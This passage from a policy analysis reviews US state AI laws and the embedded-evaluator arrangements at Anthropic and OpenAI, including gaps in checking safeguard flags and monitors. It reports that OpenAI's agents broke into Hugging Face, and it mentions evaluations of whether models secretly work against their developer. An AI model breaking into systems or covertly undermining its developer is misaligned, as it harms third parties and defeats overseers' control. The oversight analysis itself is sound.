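State laws in the United States mostly concern a company's procedures. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to publish a document describing how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents to the state. An evaluator can compare the document with what happens on her own account if it describes a specific safeguard, such as a classifier that reviews every shell command, but not if it describes only how the company makes decisions.

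Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. An annual audit works well for checking whether a company followed its own procedures, but it is poorly suited to tracking flags that can change in a minute. An auditor who looks at Tern's settings on one day in November won't notice that the checker was off from March to October. She would need the flag's full history to check which configuration was deployed during that time.

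Two California bills introduced in 2025 deal mainly with the people who would do the checking. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enroll with a state agency. SB 813, in its original form, proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and that developers of certified models get some protection in lawsuits. Enrollment might help customers identify real auditors, but it wouldn't give those auditors any access. A model's certificate wouldn't cover gates in the product around it unless the certifying body chose to examine them.

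California's existing law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires developers to report only a narrow set of incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk, and only when the model's behavior occurs outside an evaluation. According to Goyal and colleagues, it didn't require a report when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. A developer could presumably also turn off a customer's safety mechanism by mistake for a month without having to report it.

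Lawsuits offer another way to get information, because a court can order a company to hand over internal records. Those records could include flag settings, though the public may never see them. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November and, according to ITPro, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

### From the September promises to the November contracts

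The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how little access evaluators had in the summer of 2026. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance, according to Goyal and colleagues. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that the researchers had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having much worse judgment than human researchers.

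In September, Anthropic committed to having embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on September 12. Later that month, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that commits them to independent auditors. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies still have considerable control over what evaluators see and which risks they investigate.

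Anthropic's first evaluator was Faculty, a business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for Faculty's work and already had a joint business group with Accenture. In an open letter, a group of evaluators had asked that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

On October 15, Anthropic announced a broader arrangement with METR and three tiers of access for evaluators, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. On November 16, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. Two of them, Transluce and Goodfire, are research labs that study how AI models behave and work internally.

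| Evaluator | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people with company hardware, office space and internal systems; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report | First tier, with limited access; needs approval to publish |
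| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports, with redactions of confidential material |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by reward | Saved versions of the model and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks with selected models; can't publish results on internal-only models |
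| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; Goodfire will also publish some findings |

OpenAI's arrangements fall short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the program as much more restrictive than "employee level" access. Thezvi notes that the assessors can't read OpenAI's Slack and can speak only with certain staff. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired argue that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. Still, Apollo will be able to examine training records and unreleased models, which no customer could do, and OpenAI can't have a finding redacted just because it is unfavorable.

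OpenAI says its first outside assessments focus on models during training and internal use. Outsiders know least about these stages, and the assessments may give the first independent evidence about OpenAI's internal monitors. But the four assessors' published assignments don't include checking which customers have which safeguards. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of monitors but haven't settled what it will cover.

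METR has broader access at Anthropic, roughly equivalent to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. This may be enough to find out whether staff still have separate instructions for auto mode's classifier. The agreement excludes customer data, and Anthropic might count an account's flag settings as customer data. METR could avoid this problem by asking for aggregate figures, such as the share of sessions on each plan in which the classifier was active last month.
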